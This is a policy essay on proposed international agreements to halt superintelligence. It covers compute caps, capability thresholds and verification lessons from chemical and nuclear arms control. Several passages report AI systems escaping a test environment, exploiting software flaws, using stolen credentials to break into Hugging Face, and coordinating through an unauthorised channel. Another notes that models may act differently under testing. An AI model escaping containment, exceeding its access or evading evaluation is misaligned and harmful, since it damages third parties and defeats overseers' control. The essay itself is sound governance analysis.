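These limits are low. According to MIRI's *Summary* of a later version, developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ FLOP by 2025, beginning with GPT-4. The draft would rule out a new model trained with a tenth of GPT-4's computing power. The chip limit fits the training limits, which is one of its aims according to the commentary on the *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* site. An unmonitored cluster of 16 H100s, running at half its rated speed, would take about two weeks to reach the reporting threshold of 10²² FLOP and four years to reach the ban at 10²⁴. It would need about 2,000 years to match the largest training runs of 2025, so a negotiator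 could reasonably ask for a higher limit.

Most of the draft concerns enforcement. Parties would have 120 days to gather their larger clusters into declared facilities and submit a register of the chips, which they would update at least every 90 days. Article VI extends the monitoring to chip factories and creates a presumption against sales to states outside the treaty. The draft is stricter about manufacturing equipment than about chips. The *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* commentary explains that chips last only a few years, whereas a state could join, build factories and then leave with a supply for many years. Under Article VII, inspectors, cameras and power measurements would show what the chips were doing, and operators would have to switch off any that the agency could not verify.

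Articles VIII and IX restrict research, because better algorithms would let developers do more with less computing power. The restricted fields include improved training methods, more efficient AI chips and approaches to AI other than machine learning. The agency would decide which research to ban and which only to monitor. Nobody could fund, teach or publish the banned research, and the agency might interview former researchers and track their jobs and whereabouts. The Chemical Weapons Convention has no comparable ban on publishing chemistry research. As one precedent, MIRI cites a 1946 American law that made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it.

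A council of 15 states would direct the agency. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council would have seats but no veto. A majority could order an inspection of a suspect site, and the host country would have to admit the inspectors within 24 hours.

Article XII of the draft treaty allows parties, as a last resort, to sabotage, seize or bomb facilities that are developing superintelligence, including those in states outside the treaty. The parties agree not to regard such an attack as a provocation. States outside the treaty have not agreed to this, so the clause offers little protection against retaliation by one that has nuclear weapons. The draft cites the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, but the Charter refers to defence against an armed attack, and lawyers dispute how far it permits striking first. A party that wants to withdraw must give 12 months' notice and surrender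 or disable its chip clusters and chip-making equipment before it leaves, and it can still be attacked afterwards.

The draft leaves the exact definition of an AI chip and many of the monitoring methods to annexes that nobody has written. It also has no article on entry into force, so it is unclear whether the duties would begin before the United States and China both joined.

Two months later, MIRI's governance team addressed that problem in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), which kept the thresholds but put the United States and China in charge. The two would form the first council and decide unanimously, and inspectors from both would have to approve each training run in the monitored range. The two countries seem more likely to sign a pact that gives each a veto than one in which they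 could be outvoted, though every other state would have less say. The team expected that the halt might last decades and proposed to reach it in stages, beginning with a joint promise not to use AI to attack critical infrastructure. It conceded that the political will did not yet exist.

### Red lines and a ban on superintelligence

Campaigners launched the Global Call for AI Red Lines at the United Nations on 22 September 2025. It urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on limits that AI must not cross, and to make them "operational, with robust enforcement mechanisms". Unlike the drafts above, it has many prominent signatories but does not include the text of an agreement. The campaign's launch release, *Former Heads of State, Nobel Laureates, and Thought Leaders Urge International Agreement* (2025), reports support from more than 200 people and 70 organisations. The supporters include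 Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland, ten Nobel laureates, Harari, and senior staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. Two research groups, the French Center for AI Safety and The Future Society, organised the call with a centre at the University of California, Berkeley.

The call does not specify what the red lines should be. Briefly's *'Red Lines' call to regulate AI could complicate enterprise compliance* reported some candidates, including AI in command of nuclear weapons, mass surveillance, AI that passes itself off as a person, and systems that copy or greatly improve themselves without permission. These would require different kinds of rules. A government can order its generals not to let a model launch missiles. Because it cannot order a model not to copy itself, a rule against self-copying would have to require developers to show beforehand that a system will not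 do so, and developers cannot reliably show this with current tests. Leaving the list open probably helped the campaign attract so many signatories, but it left the most contentious work to the negotiators.

The campaign cited the agreements on biological weapons and human cloning as precedents. These support the idea that states can declare something off limits, but they are much weaker support for robust enforcement, since the biological weapons agreement has no inspectors and the cloning agreement has few parties.

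A month later, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, asked only for a ban on developing superintelligence. Its *Statement on Superintelligence* said the ban should last until scientists broadly agree that development can be safe and controlled, and the public firmly supports it. The statement has more than 70,000 signatures, including some from a parallel petition. The first signatories covered an unusual political range. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named the Duke and Duchess of Sussex and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, alongside Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI. The AI Safety Newsletter counted five Nobel laureates and described the signatories as the broadest group ever to support an open letter on AI safety.

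The statement is not binding, and it does not specify whether the prohibition should come from a treaty or from national laws, who would judge that scientists agreed, or how the public would give its consent. Still, unlike the halt that Lander's group proposed for heritable genome editing, the prohibition would have no fixed end date, so people who want to build superintelligence would have to make their case first.

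People who support a halt to AI do not always support limits on human enhancement. Yudkowsky has argued that humanity should use the time gained by a halt to make people more intelligent, in the hope that they could then work out how to build superintelligence safely. A worldwide ban on heritable editing would rule out one way of raising intelligence. Harari signed the Red Lines call and wants international rules on both technologies, so the campaigns share some supporters but are not a single movement.

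### An agency and a slower pace

An accident in July 2026 gave the campaign for rules a concrete example. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had broken out of a closed test environment. The models found a previously unknown software flaw that gave them access to the internet. They then used stolen credentials and further flaws to break into the live systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models for other developers. The Center on International Cooperation's *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026) reports that a UN scientific panel later described a swarm of agents that had coordinated through an unauthorised message board.

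Employees of leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" the same month. They wanted the companies to have the option of slowing down later, with support from a third party. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had spoken to many of the signatories, told Fortune that "they don't want a pause". Such an option requires little of a company today, which helps to explain its appeal, but it will not restrain any company until someone decides who may use it and on what evidence.

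Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, published an essay called *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September. The news agency ANI reported that he proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match that commitment, and Elon Musk endorsed the essay. The other two steps depend on competitors and governments, which Amodei could not commit to them.

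Nine days later the president of Finland and the prime minister of Norway launched *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). At first 22 leaders signed it, from 20 countries and the European Commission. They included the heads of government of Germany, Canada, Australia, Spain and Singapore and the presidents of South Africa, Kenya and Kazakhstan. They made three requests:

- Companies should adopt transparent safety protocols, including mandatory testing before release and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks.
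- Governments should coordinate their standards, share reports of serious incidents and make sure that every region has access to expertise and trusted evaluation.
- UN member states should "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and call states together when AI crosses certain thresholds of capability.

The call mentions recent AI systems that got round testing safeguards and gained unauthorised access to real systems. The Jakarta Post's *Leaders push for global AI safeguards as UN week opens* (2026) and other reports took the July intrusion to be the main case, though the call does not name Hugging Face. Anews' *Norway, Finland propose international body to oversee AI development* (2026) reports that Norwegian prime minister Jonas Gahr Støre compared the proposed institution to the International Atomic Energy Agency.

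That agency can inspect nuclear material because states have signed agreements that let it in. The September call does not require states to admit inspectors. It is not binding, founds no agency and gives no figure for the thresholds, according to Hindustan Times' *World leaders call for global oversight of frontier AI models* (2026). The call also addresses the word "mandatory" to companies, which cannot compel one another. Governments could compel them, but the United States and China, where most of the leading developers are, did not sign. Neither did Britain, France, Japan or India.

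Some campaigners thought the call was too weak. Aguirre (2026), president of the Future of Life Institute, welcomed it in a *Statement* but wanted every country to license AI companies, make executives criminally liable for serious harm, shut out firms that fail basic safety requirements, and halt work on AI that improves itself. A government could do most of this without a treaty, at least within its own market.

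The Red Lines deadline is about to pass without an agreement. On 23 November 2026, António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risk "within the next year", as quoted in The Times of Israel's *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year* (2026). If they accept his timetable, the deadline moves to late 2027. His request is also softer than the campaign's, because he asked for a framework based on principles, with independent oversight, rather than a list of prohibitions. He leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to pursue it. Euronews' *UN chief urges nations to establish AI safety safeguards within a year* (2026) reported his warning that people need international oversight to keep control of the technology.

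Guterres had set a separate deadline of 2026 for autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human control. States missed that deadline too. Talks in Geneva ended on 21 November with an agreement to spend two more years on the elements of a possible accord, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Most countries there supported work towards a treaty, and activists blamed Russia and the United States for the weaker result. Autonomous weapons are a narrower subject than advanced AI, yet states have discussed them for well over a decade without agreeing on a treaty, so a general agreement on red lines within one year was never likely.

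### Objections and replies

One objection is that binding rules would come too early. Nobody has built a superintelligence, and a treaty written around today's training methods might not cover later ones. Experts also disagree about the danger. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38 per cent of respondents at leading AI conferences saw at least a 10 per cent chance of an outcome as bad as human extinction. That share is alarming, but most respondents put the chance lower.

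Supporters of a treaty reply that waiting is also risky. Miotti, who now runs the campaign group ControlAI, argued in the magazine Persuasion in June 2026 that better algorithms and more efficient chips could within a few years make it possible to build superintelligence with too little hardware to monitor. The drafts also allow for revision. Under the draft published with the book, the head of the agency could change a threshold immediately in an emergency, but the change would need the council's approval after 30 days. This addresses the concern that rules would be rigid, but does less to address the concern about ignorance, because the agency would still have to know where to set the threshold.

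Matthias Spielkamp of AlgorithmWatch, a German civil-rights group, objected in cash.ch's *Staatschefs fordern strenge Kontrolle hochentwickelter KI* that a worldwide agreement would take years to negotiate while the companies carried on. He thought the European Union and the United States could restrain them now by enforcing existing European rules and the laws against hacking, with prison for executives and fines in the billions. Existing law could do a good deal, and a government can enforce it while negotiating a treaty. But such enforcement mostly follows harm, so it does not help much if the harm is as large as the drafters fear. European and American courts also cannot stop a project in a country that protects it.

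Another concern is that the drafts would give one agency too much power. It would decide who may own chips and which research people may publish, and under the 2025 revision it would answer to two governments. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026) raised a similar concern that talks between Washington and Beijing might end in rules for everyone else. A common reply is that power over AI is already concentrated. Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, told the Human Rights Council in September 2026 that a handful of men hold almost unlimited power over AI (Stanciuc, *UN rights chief calls for international red lines on AI*, 2026). Scher and colleagues add that a halt would reduce the danger of AI-driven surveillance and repression.

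Türk's point is a good reason for some public control, but it does not show that this agency could be safely trusted with it. The 15-member council, with ten elected seats, is the better answer, since no one or two states could direct it. The objection is strongest against plans that let an international body build systems that no one else may build. Supporters of such plans need a very good explanation of why a shared laboratory should build a system that is too dangerous for any state to build. Miotti's 2023 draft comes close to such a plan, because its agency would research highly powerful systems and could lift the moratorium once it had compelling evidence that it could build them safely.

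Critics also object that a halt would give up benefits in fields such as medicine and science. CIVICUS Lens' *Setting clear red lines for AI is not about stifling innovation* describes the aim of red lines as preventing catastrophic misuse, and a ban on AI in nuclear command would not delay drug development. Supporters of compute caps answer that people could keep using existing models, and that the council could exempt fields such as medical technology and self-driving cars.

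That answer is only partly convincing. A cap at 10²⁴ FLOP would stop developers from making better general models, which is what most of the industry does. The draft published with the book even restricts research that makes AI cheaper to use. The later version is narrower, restricting research on general-purpose training methods only if it would greatly increase capability or greatly cut the computing power needed. The loss would still be large. Whether it is worth accepting depends almost entirely on how likely one thinks the catastrophe is, and the experts in the survey disagreed widely about that.

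The hardest objection is that a treaty would reward whoever broke it, because honest states would stop and a state that cheated would take the sole lead. Scher and colleagues accept this objection for halts that cover only some countries. They estimate that if only the United States paused, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months, and that if both countries paused without worldwide enforcement, someone else would catch up in perhaps a couple of years.

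In Persuasion, Miotti gives two replies to the objection that countries would cheat. The first is that no country has an interest in building something that could overpower its own security forces. That argument holds only if every government believes it would lose control. A government confident of keeping control would have a reason to build it, and the secrecy around such projects would make its confidence hard to correct. The second reply is that cheating would be difficult, at least while training needs so much hardware. One Taiwanese firm, TSMC, makes nearly all the most advanced AI chips using machines from one Dutch firm, ASML, and satellites can detect large data centres being built.

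He also compares the task to stopping the spread of nuclear weapons, which people once thought hopeless, and notes that nobody has used one in war since 1945. The comparison is weaker than it seems. The effort that produced the Non-Proliferation Treaty did not stop India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea from acquiring the bomb, and the world has survived. But the drafters at MIRI regard even one superintelligence as comparable to a large nuclear war, so by their standard an AI treaty that worked only as well as the nuclear one would fail.

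### The American refusal

The present US government rejects the premise of most of these proposals. On 23 September 2026, the UN Security Council held its first meeting on the safety risks of increasingly capable AI. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, told the council that international dialogue on AI "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", according to the Center on International Cooperation. President Trump had rejected any international scheme to govern AI the day before, and has preferred a voluntary accord with American companies. His government talks to China about AI, and the two have agreed on a channel for reporting incidents, but they only share information, without limiting what either can do.

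The refusal affects some proposals more than others. Without Washington, the September signatories could begin to require testing before a model goes on sale in their own countries, share incident reports and set up an institution to compare results. American companies would have to meet the testing requirements to sell there. A cap on training, however, would have to apply in American data centres, and no coalition could impose it there without the consent of the United States.

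## Defining what is forbidden

A rule on a dual-use technology has to separate permitted activities from forbidden ones that may use the same materials, machines and staff. Negotiators have defined what is forbidden by purpose, by a list of named items, by quantity and by technique. Working treaties usually combine several of these methods, because each leaves different gaps.

### Purpose

Article I of the Biological Weapons Convention forbids parties to develop, make, stockpile, acquire or keep any biological agent or toxin of a type or in a quantity that has no medical, protective or other peaceful justification. It names no specific microbes. Lawyers call this kind of rule a general-purpose criterion. Article II of the Chemical Weapons Convention also uses one, treating every toxic chemical as a chemical weapon unless its holder intends it for a permitted purpose and holds a type and quantity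 that fit that purpose. Permitted purposes include industry, farming, research, medicine, protection against chemical weapons and law enforcement.

This approach covers ordinary substances as well as ones that did not exist when diplomats wrote the treaty. Chlorine is on none of the chemical convention's lists, but investigators from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which administers the convention, concluded that the Syrian air force had used it as a chemical weapon in the town of Saraqib in 2018.

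The weakness of a ban based on purpose is that intentions are hard to see. A vaccine laboratory and a weapons laboratory can grow the same bacterium in the same tank. James Lewis of CEPA, a Washington think tank, recalls that restrictions on breweries were considered in early efforts to control biological weapons, because brewing equipment can also produce weapons agents. States also dispute which purposes are innocent. In 2002, Russian forces pumped a gas based on fentanyl into a Moscow theatre to end a siege, and more than 120 hostages died. The parties to the chemical convention did not decide until December 2021 that spraying such drugs, which act on the brain, does not count as law enforcement.

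### Lists

The Chemical Weapons Convention therefore adds three lists, called schedules, which settle what companies and governments must declare and what inspectors look at. The text of the convention, which the OPCW publishes, warns that the schedules "do not constitute a definition of chemical weapons". They sort chemicals by danger and by commercial use:

- Schedule 1 contains chemicals that states have made as weapons, or that closely resemble these, and that have little or no peaceful use. Sarin, VX, mustard gas and ricin are on it.
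- Schedule 2 contains chemicals that pose a significant risk but that industry does not make in large amounts, such as thiodiglycol, an ink solvent from which a chemist can make mustard gas.
- Schedule 3 contains chemicals that industry may make in bulk, such as phosgene, a gas of the First World War that is now an ingredient of plastics.

The schedules stayed unchanged for more than 20 years, although they omitted Novichoks, a group of nerve agents that Soviet chemists had developed and Western governments knew of by the 1990s. *Updating the CWC* (Costanzi and Koblentz, 2020) explains that these governments did not ask to list them because they feared exposing intelligence sources and publicizing a new class of poison. In March 2018 an attacker used a Novichok against Sergei Skripal, a former Russian agent, in the English city of Salisbury. That summer a local woman, Dawn Sturgess, died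 after using a discarded perfume bottle that contained it. Britain blamed Russia, which denied involvement.

The poisoning was already a breach under the general-purpose criterion, but listing the Novichoks would also require states to declare the places that make them and admit inspectors. Canada, the Netherlands and the United States proposed listing two broad families of chemicals in October 2018, and Russia proposed five groups a month later. The OPCW's Executive Council backed the joint proposal but not the Russian one. Russia then objected, so both proposals went to the annual conference of all the parties. OPCW staff had found that Russia's fifth group did not meet the criteria, and Russia dropped it. The conference then adopted the rest by consensus in November 2019. The changes took effect on 7 June 2020, according to the OPCW's *Consolidated Text of the Changes to Schedule 1* (2019).

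The Chemical Weapons Convention makes its schedules, which list the chemicals it controls, easier to change than its articles. A single vote against an amendment to an article defeats it, and if the amendment passes, every state that voted for it must ratify it before it takes effect. A change to the schedules passes if the Executive Council recommends it and no party objects within 90 days. If a party objects, the conference decides, by a two-thirds majority if it cannot reach consensus, so one state can delay a change but not veto it. Adding Novichok agents to the schedules took more than 19 months from the first proposal to legal effect.

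The drafters made two of the new entries very broad. *Adding Novichok Nerve Agents to the CWC Annex on Chemicals* (Kelle, 2022) puts the number of possible molecules at about 300 billion, excluding ring-shaped variants. Another entry names a single compound. Costanzi and Koblentz warned in April 2020 that this entry did not cover close relatives of that compound, and that the list omitted one known family of Novichoks altogether. In August 2020, just over two months after the new list took effect, someone poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with a Novichok that was not on it. The OPCW found that the poison combined features of two listed entries, a description that fits the omitted family.

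Kelle, a former OPCW official, concludes that no list will ever be complete. Broader entries cover more chemicals but are harder to use, because a customs officer probably cannot tell whether a molecule belongs to a listed family, though a chemist usually can.

### Quantity and technique

The convention also limits amounts of Schedule 1 chemicals, as set out in the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*. A state may have no more than one tonne of them in total, and only for research, medicine, pharmaceuticals or protection. It makes them mainly at one small facility. Other approved sites may make up to 10 kilograms a year each, and a laboratory that makes less than 100 grams a year for research or medicine need not declare its production.

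These limits make sense against an army, which would need many tonnes of nerve gas to fight with it, but they do little to stop an assassin. A few milligrams of VX on the skin can kill, so 100 grams contains thousands of lethal doses. Quantity limits are even less effective for microbes, because a laboratory can grow a large stock from one vial.

A rule about technique forbids a method regardless of motive. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, for example, bans every nuclear explosion, including explosions to dig canals or mines. India had described its first test, in 1974, as peaceful, and seismometers cannot distinguish a peaceful explosion from a military one. Few states still valued the civilian uses by the time the treaty was drafted, and banning them too meant that instruments could detect violations.

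### Treatment, enhancement and the heritable line

A ban on human enhancement would be a rule about purpose and would be hard to apply even to fairly simple edits, such as disabling PCSK9, the cholesterol gene that the Columbia team edited in embryos. Some people are born with a variant that disables one copy of the gene. Jonathan Cohen and colleagues reported in 2006 that Black Americans with such variants had 28 per cent less LDL cholesterol than those without them, and 88 per cent less coronary heart disease. A doctor who disables the gene in the liver of a patient with inherited high cholesterol is treating a disease. If she does the same for a healthy 30-year-old, she has no disease to treat, but nobody would call a statin for the same person an enhancement.

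The Hastings Center's briefing describes enhancement as raising abilities "beyond the existing range for that person or his cohort". If resistance to disease counts as an ability, the edit takes a healthy adult beyond his own range, but not beyond the range of a population in which some people have the variant from birth.

Edits that protect against infection are no easier to classify as treatment or enhancement. In the embryos that became the twins, He Jiankui tried to disable CCR5, a gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. About 1 per cent of people of northern European descent have no working copy of the gene and are highly resistant to HIV, but the variant responsible is almost absent in China. If the standard is what is normal in the child's population, the same edit might count as an enhancement in Shenzhen but not in Stockholm. Mice without the gene also learn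 better in some experiments, so parents could give HIV as their reason while hoping for a cleverer child. People who lack the gene also tend to become more seriously ill from West Nile virus, so whether the edit is an improvement depends on where the child lives.

A list of diseases for which gene editing is permitted would be clearer. Britain's fertility regulator already keeps a list of conditions for which clinics may test embryos. For an international list, states would have to agree on whether to include inherited deafness, for example, and they would have to debate the list again with every new finding about genetic risk. Limiting the amount of DNA that may be changed would not help, because changing one letter can be enough to alter a trait.

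Distinguishing heritable from non-heritable changes avoids most of these disputes. An official needs to establish only whether a clinic put an edited embryo into a womb, not what the parents hoped for or whether high cholesterol is a disease. The distinction also reflects a moral difference, since descendants cannot refuse a change they inherit. The 2002 draft treaty relies entirely on this distinction, and Article 13 of the Oviedo Convention combines it with a test of purpose.

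But this line forbids an edit to prevent a fatal disease while allowing most enhancement. It does not cover embryo selection, which affects descendants without altering DNA. Selection has had small effects so far. Ehud Karavani and colleagues estimated in 2019 that choosing the best of ten embryos by genetic score would add about 2.5 IQ points on average, though better prediction would raise the figure. The line also does not cover drugs, brain devices, edits to an adult's muscles, or the powered frames that the American military has funded, which could let soldiers carry up to 17 times their normal load. The Hastings Center worries that people may have little real choice about enhancement if their competitors take it up. That pressure can arise whether or not a change is heritable.

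It is also unclear which techniques count as genetic modification. In mitochondrial donation, a clinic combines the parents' nuclear DNA with a donor's egg so that the child does not inherit a disease of the mitochondria, small structures in the cell that have a few genes of their own. A girl born this way can pass the donor's mitochondrial genes to her children. Britain has allowed the procedure since 2015, reasoning that it is not genetic modification because it does not alter the nuclear DNA. If a treaty left "modification" undefined, each party could make similar exceptions.

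### Limits on training compute

Purpose is a poor basis for a general rule on advanced AI. A general system has no single purpose, and the accident that many drafters fear most, losing control of a system, would be unintended. A purpose rule does cover deliberate misuse. A state that used AI to design a pathogen for an attack would already breach the Biological Weapons Convention, and Lewis, in his CEPA article, would rather amend such treaties than write a new one for AI. A list of forbidden models would be out of date within months. The most detailed drafts therefore rely mainly on quantity, measured by the computing power (compute) used in training.

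For the usual kind of language model, engineers estimate training compute as six times the number of parameters times the number of training tokens. Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words and fragments of words from which it learns. Running one token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. Working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more. A model with 7 billion parameters and 2 trillion tokens, the size of the smallest Llama 2 model that Meta released in 2023, therefore needs:

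6 × (7 × 10⁹) × (2 × 10¹²) = 8.4 × 10²² FLOP

That is about a twelfth of a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP. Much of the appeal of a compute cap is that this calculation is easy. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) defends compute thresholds as objective and usable by officials before a dangerous model exists. It also considers memory speed and the bandwidth between chips, but rejects them as too complicated and variable to trigger a halt.

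Even a numerical cap on training compute needs careful wording. Miotti's draft treaty defines FLOP as operations on 32-bit numbers, but developers now do most of their training with less precise 16-bit or 8-bit numbers. A developer could argue that these operations don't count toward the cap.

A larger problem is that a fixed cap weakens over time, because developers keep finding ways to get the same performance from less compute. If the compute needed for a given result falls to a third each year, then after *t* years a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows results that would have taken 10²⁴ × 3ᵗ FLOP at the start. The table shows what a developer could achieve within the cap, measured in this way.

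| Years after the cap begins | Threefold yearly gains | Sixfold yearly gains |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 1 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 1 | 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 2 | 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 36 × 10²⁴ FLOP |
| 3 | 27 × 10²⁴ FLOP | 216 × 10²⁴ FLOP |

GPT-4 probably took about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train. If the cap had taken effect when OpenAI trained it, developers could have matched GPT-4 within the cap in less than three years at the slower rate, and in less than two at the faster one.

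The true rate is uncertain. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024, from language models published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to 14 months. That is a gain of about 2.8 times a year (range 1.8 to 5.3). Dario Amodei guessed about fourfold in January 2025. Sixfold is a little above these figures, but a cautious negotiator might plan for it. A treaty would not stop the gains, but it would probably slow them, since developers could no longer run the largest experiments and some improvements help only in large models.

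The obvious remedy is to lower the cap, but this would eventually mean monitoring much smaller clusters as well. To hold capability steady for two years, a cap of 10²⁴ would have to fall to about 1.1 × 10²³ at the threefold rate, or 2.8 × 10²² at the sixfold rate. At the threefold rate, the cap would reach the level of the 7-billion-parameter model in about two and a quarter years. Sixteen H100 chips, the most that MIRI's draft would leave unmonitored, could train that model in about four months.

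Revision also has to be quick. Miotti's draft calls its thresholds "imperfect proxies" and provides for yearly reviews. The European Union's AI Act, which applies extra duties to models above 10²⁵ FLOP, lets the European Commission change the figure without the full legislative process, and Al Ramiah and colleagues want regulators to have similar powers. The procedure for changing the chemical schedules would be too slow. In the time the Novichok change took, a compute cap would have become nearly six times looser at the threefold rate and 18 times looser at the sixfold rate.

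Training compute also leaves out much of what happens after the main training run. Developers can reward a model for correct answers to mathematics problems in post-training, for example, and then let the finished model work longer on each question. When OpenAI announced its o1 model in September 2024, it reported that the model solved 74 per cent of the problems in an American mathematics exam with one attempt at each. The same model solved 93 per cent with 1,000 attempts at each and a scoring program to choose among them. Drafters can count later training towards the cap or limit it separately, as MIRI's draft does, but neither approach controls how long people run a finished model.

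Missile controls face a similar trade-off. Lewis cites the Missile Technology Control Regime, an export-control group whose members restrict missiles by payload and range. Its strictest rules apply to missiles that can carry at least 500 kilograms at least 300 kilometres. Engineers can trade payload for range, but physics determines how much range they gain, so members can allow for it. Nobody has an equally stable formula for trading training compute for running time. Lewis argues that people do not yet understand AI well enough to set durable thresholds. This seems right for any fixed number, but it is less persuasive against one that an agency can change quickly. He also notes that in conventional arms talks China used to propose thresholds that covered American weapons but not its own. Negotiators choosing a compute cap would be tempted to do the same.

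### Capability thresholds

A capability threshold forbids AI that can do a particular dangerous thing, however little compute was used to train it. This is closer to what people fear than a compute threshold is, because models trained with equal compute can differ greatly in what they can do. The 2023 US executive order accounted for these differences crudely, by requiring reports on most models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP but lowering the figure to 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences.

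Testing an AI model reveals only the capabilities that testers manage to draw out, and someone with better prompts or tools may later draw out more. A model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested. Al Ramiah and colleagues add that tests for known dangers cannot find unknown ones. Developers also cannot test a model until they have at least partly trained it, and by then someone may have stolen it or used it.

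Miotti's draft would ban human-level AI but defines it loosely, as "human-level performance at a wide variety of intellectual tasks", without naming the tasks or the test. A government that wanted to continue could point to a task at which its model failed, while a rival could point to those at which it succeeded. The ban resembles the general-purpose criterion in the chemical convention, which covers chemicals missing from the convention's list. That criterion worked after the Navalny poisoning because doctors had a patient and laboratories could identify the poison. A dangerous AI model may give no such sign until it causes harm.

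Al Ramiah and colleagues suggest using capability tests to adjust the compute threshold instead of replacing it. The agency would lower the threshold whenever a model reached a given score on a broad set of tests with less compute than earlier models needed. They would also want a substantial safety margin, because the tests are imprecise. This is a sensible use of tests, which are better at comparing models than at proving one safe. But the agency would have to learn of each improvement. If a developer kept a more efficient method secret, the threshold would stay too high for everyone.

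## Checking that parties comply

Governments want evidence before they rely on a rival's promise to keep to a limit. Verification supplies it in four steps. Each party declares the materials, sites or activities the agreement covers. An agency monitors them, for example with cameras, seals and regular reports. Inspectors then visit to compare the declaration with what they find and, where the agreement allows it, to look for things the declaration left out. Finally, somebody has to judge whether the evidence shows compliance. Most serious failures so far have involved things a state did not declare.

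### Nuclear material

The Non-Proliferation Treaty obliges its parties without nuclear weapons to accept safeguards from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). Safeguards are mainly bookkeeping. A plant's operator measures the uranium or plutonium that comes in, goes out and stays on site, and the state reports the figures. Inspectors check samples with their own instruments, seal containers and review recordings from cameras they have installed. They then work out how much material is unaccounted for:

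opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock

The result is never exactly zero, because instruments have errors and some material sticks in pipes. The IAEA therefore needs a measure of how large a gap matters. It uses the "significant quantity", which is roughly the amount from which a state might be able to make one nuclear explosive, allowing for losses in processing. The James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* lists the main values:

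- 8 kilograms of plutonium
- 8 kilograms of uranium-233
- 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium, which is at least 20 per cent uranium-235
- 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium below that level

Critics think the figures are too high. The Nagasaki bomb contained about 6 kilograms of plutonium, and later designs need less.

The IAEA also sets goals for how soon inspectors should detect a loss. According to a glossary text held by the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the goal is one month for plutonium or highly enriched uranium that has not been in a reactor, three months for the same materials in irradiated fuel, and one year for material that must first be further enriched or irradiated in a reactor. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* explains that the agency assumes the state has already built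 and tested every other part of a bomb, so the time allowed for detection should roughly match the time needed to turn the material into weapon parts. The agency can accept longer intervals in a state where it has found no sign of undeclared nuclear work.

These goals are hard to meet by bookkeeping in a large plant. If a reprocessing plant separates 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and the yearly balance has a standard error of 1 per cent, the error is 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. For inspectors to have a 95 per cent chance of noticing a theft, with a 5 per cent risk of a false alarm, the thief would have to take about 260 kilograms, or 3.3 times the standard error. Inspectors at such plants therefore draw up balances more often and depend heavily on cameras and seals.

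Iraq used a simpler method, which was to hide its enrichment work in buildings that inspectors did not visit. It had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1969, and in the 1980s inspectors went to its research centre at Tuwaitha about twice a year and found the declared reactor fuel in place. Elsewhere in the same complex, Iraqi scientists were learning to enrich uranium with large electromagnets, a method the United States had used in the Second World War and then given up as inefficient. Iraq was also building a plant at Tarmiya to use this method and working on centrifuges. The agency could in principle request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it had never done so, and its inspectors went only to agreed points in declared buildings.

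The programme was discovered after Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991 and the UN Security Council gave inspectors the right to go anywhere. That June they photographed trucks carrying the magnets away while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. The inspectors later learned that after invading Kuwait in August 1990, Iraq had started a crash project to make a bomb from the safeguarded reactor fuel, and hoped to finish before the agency could react. The agency's records had been accurate for the material Iraq declared, but they covered nothing else.

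The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol, a model agreement approved by its board in 1997. A state that accepts it must also declare its uranium mines, its research on the nuclear fuel cycle, its factories for centrifuge parts and its exports of specialised equipment. Inspectors can visit such places at 24 hours' notice, or two hours' if they are already on the site. They can also take dust samples from surfaces, and a few particles of uranium are enough to show how highly it was enriched. In 2003, dust samples from Natanz in Iran contained highly enriched uranium that did not match Iran's declarations.

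The protocol does not let inspectors search a country at will, and states can decline to adopt it. The IAEA counted 136 states with a protocol in force in about 2021, not including Brazil and Egypt. The scope of the agency's yearly conclusions depends on the access it has had. For a state with a protocol, it can conclude that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency's conclusion for 2024 covered only the particular items under safeguards in India, Israel and Pakistan, and only selected facilities in the five nuclear-weapon states in the treaty.

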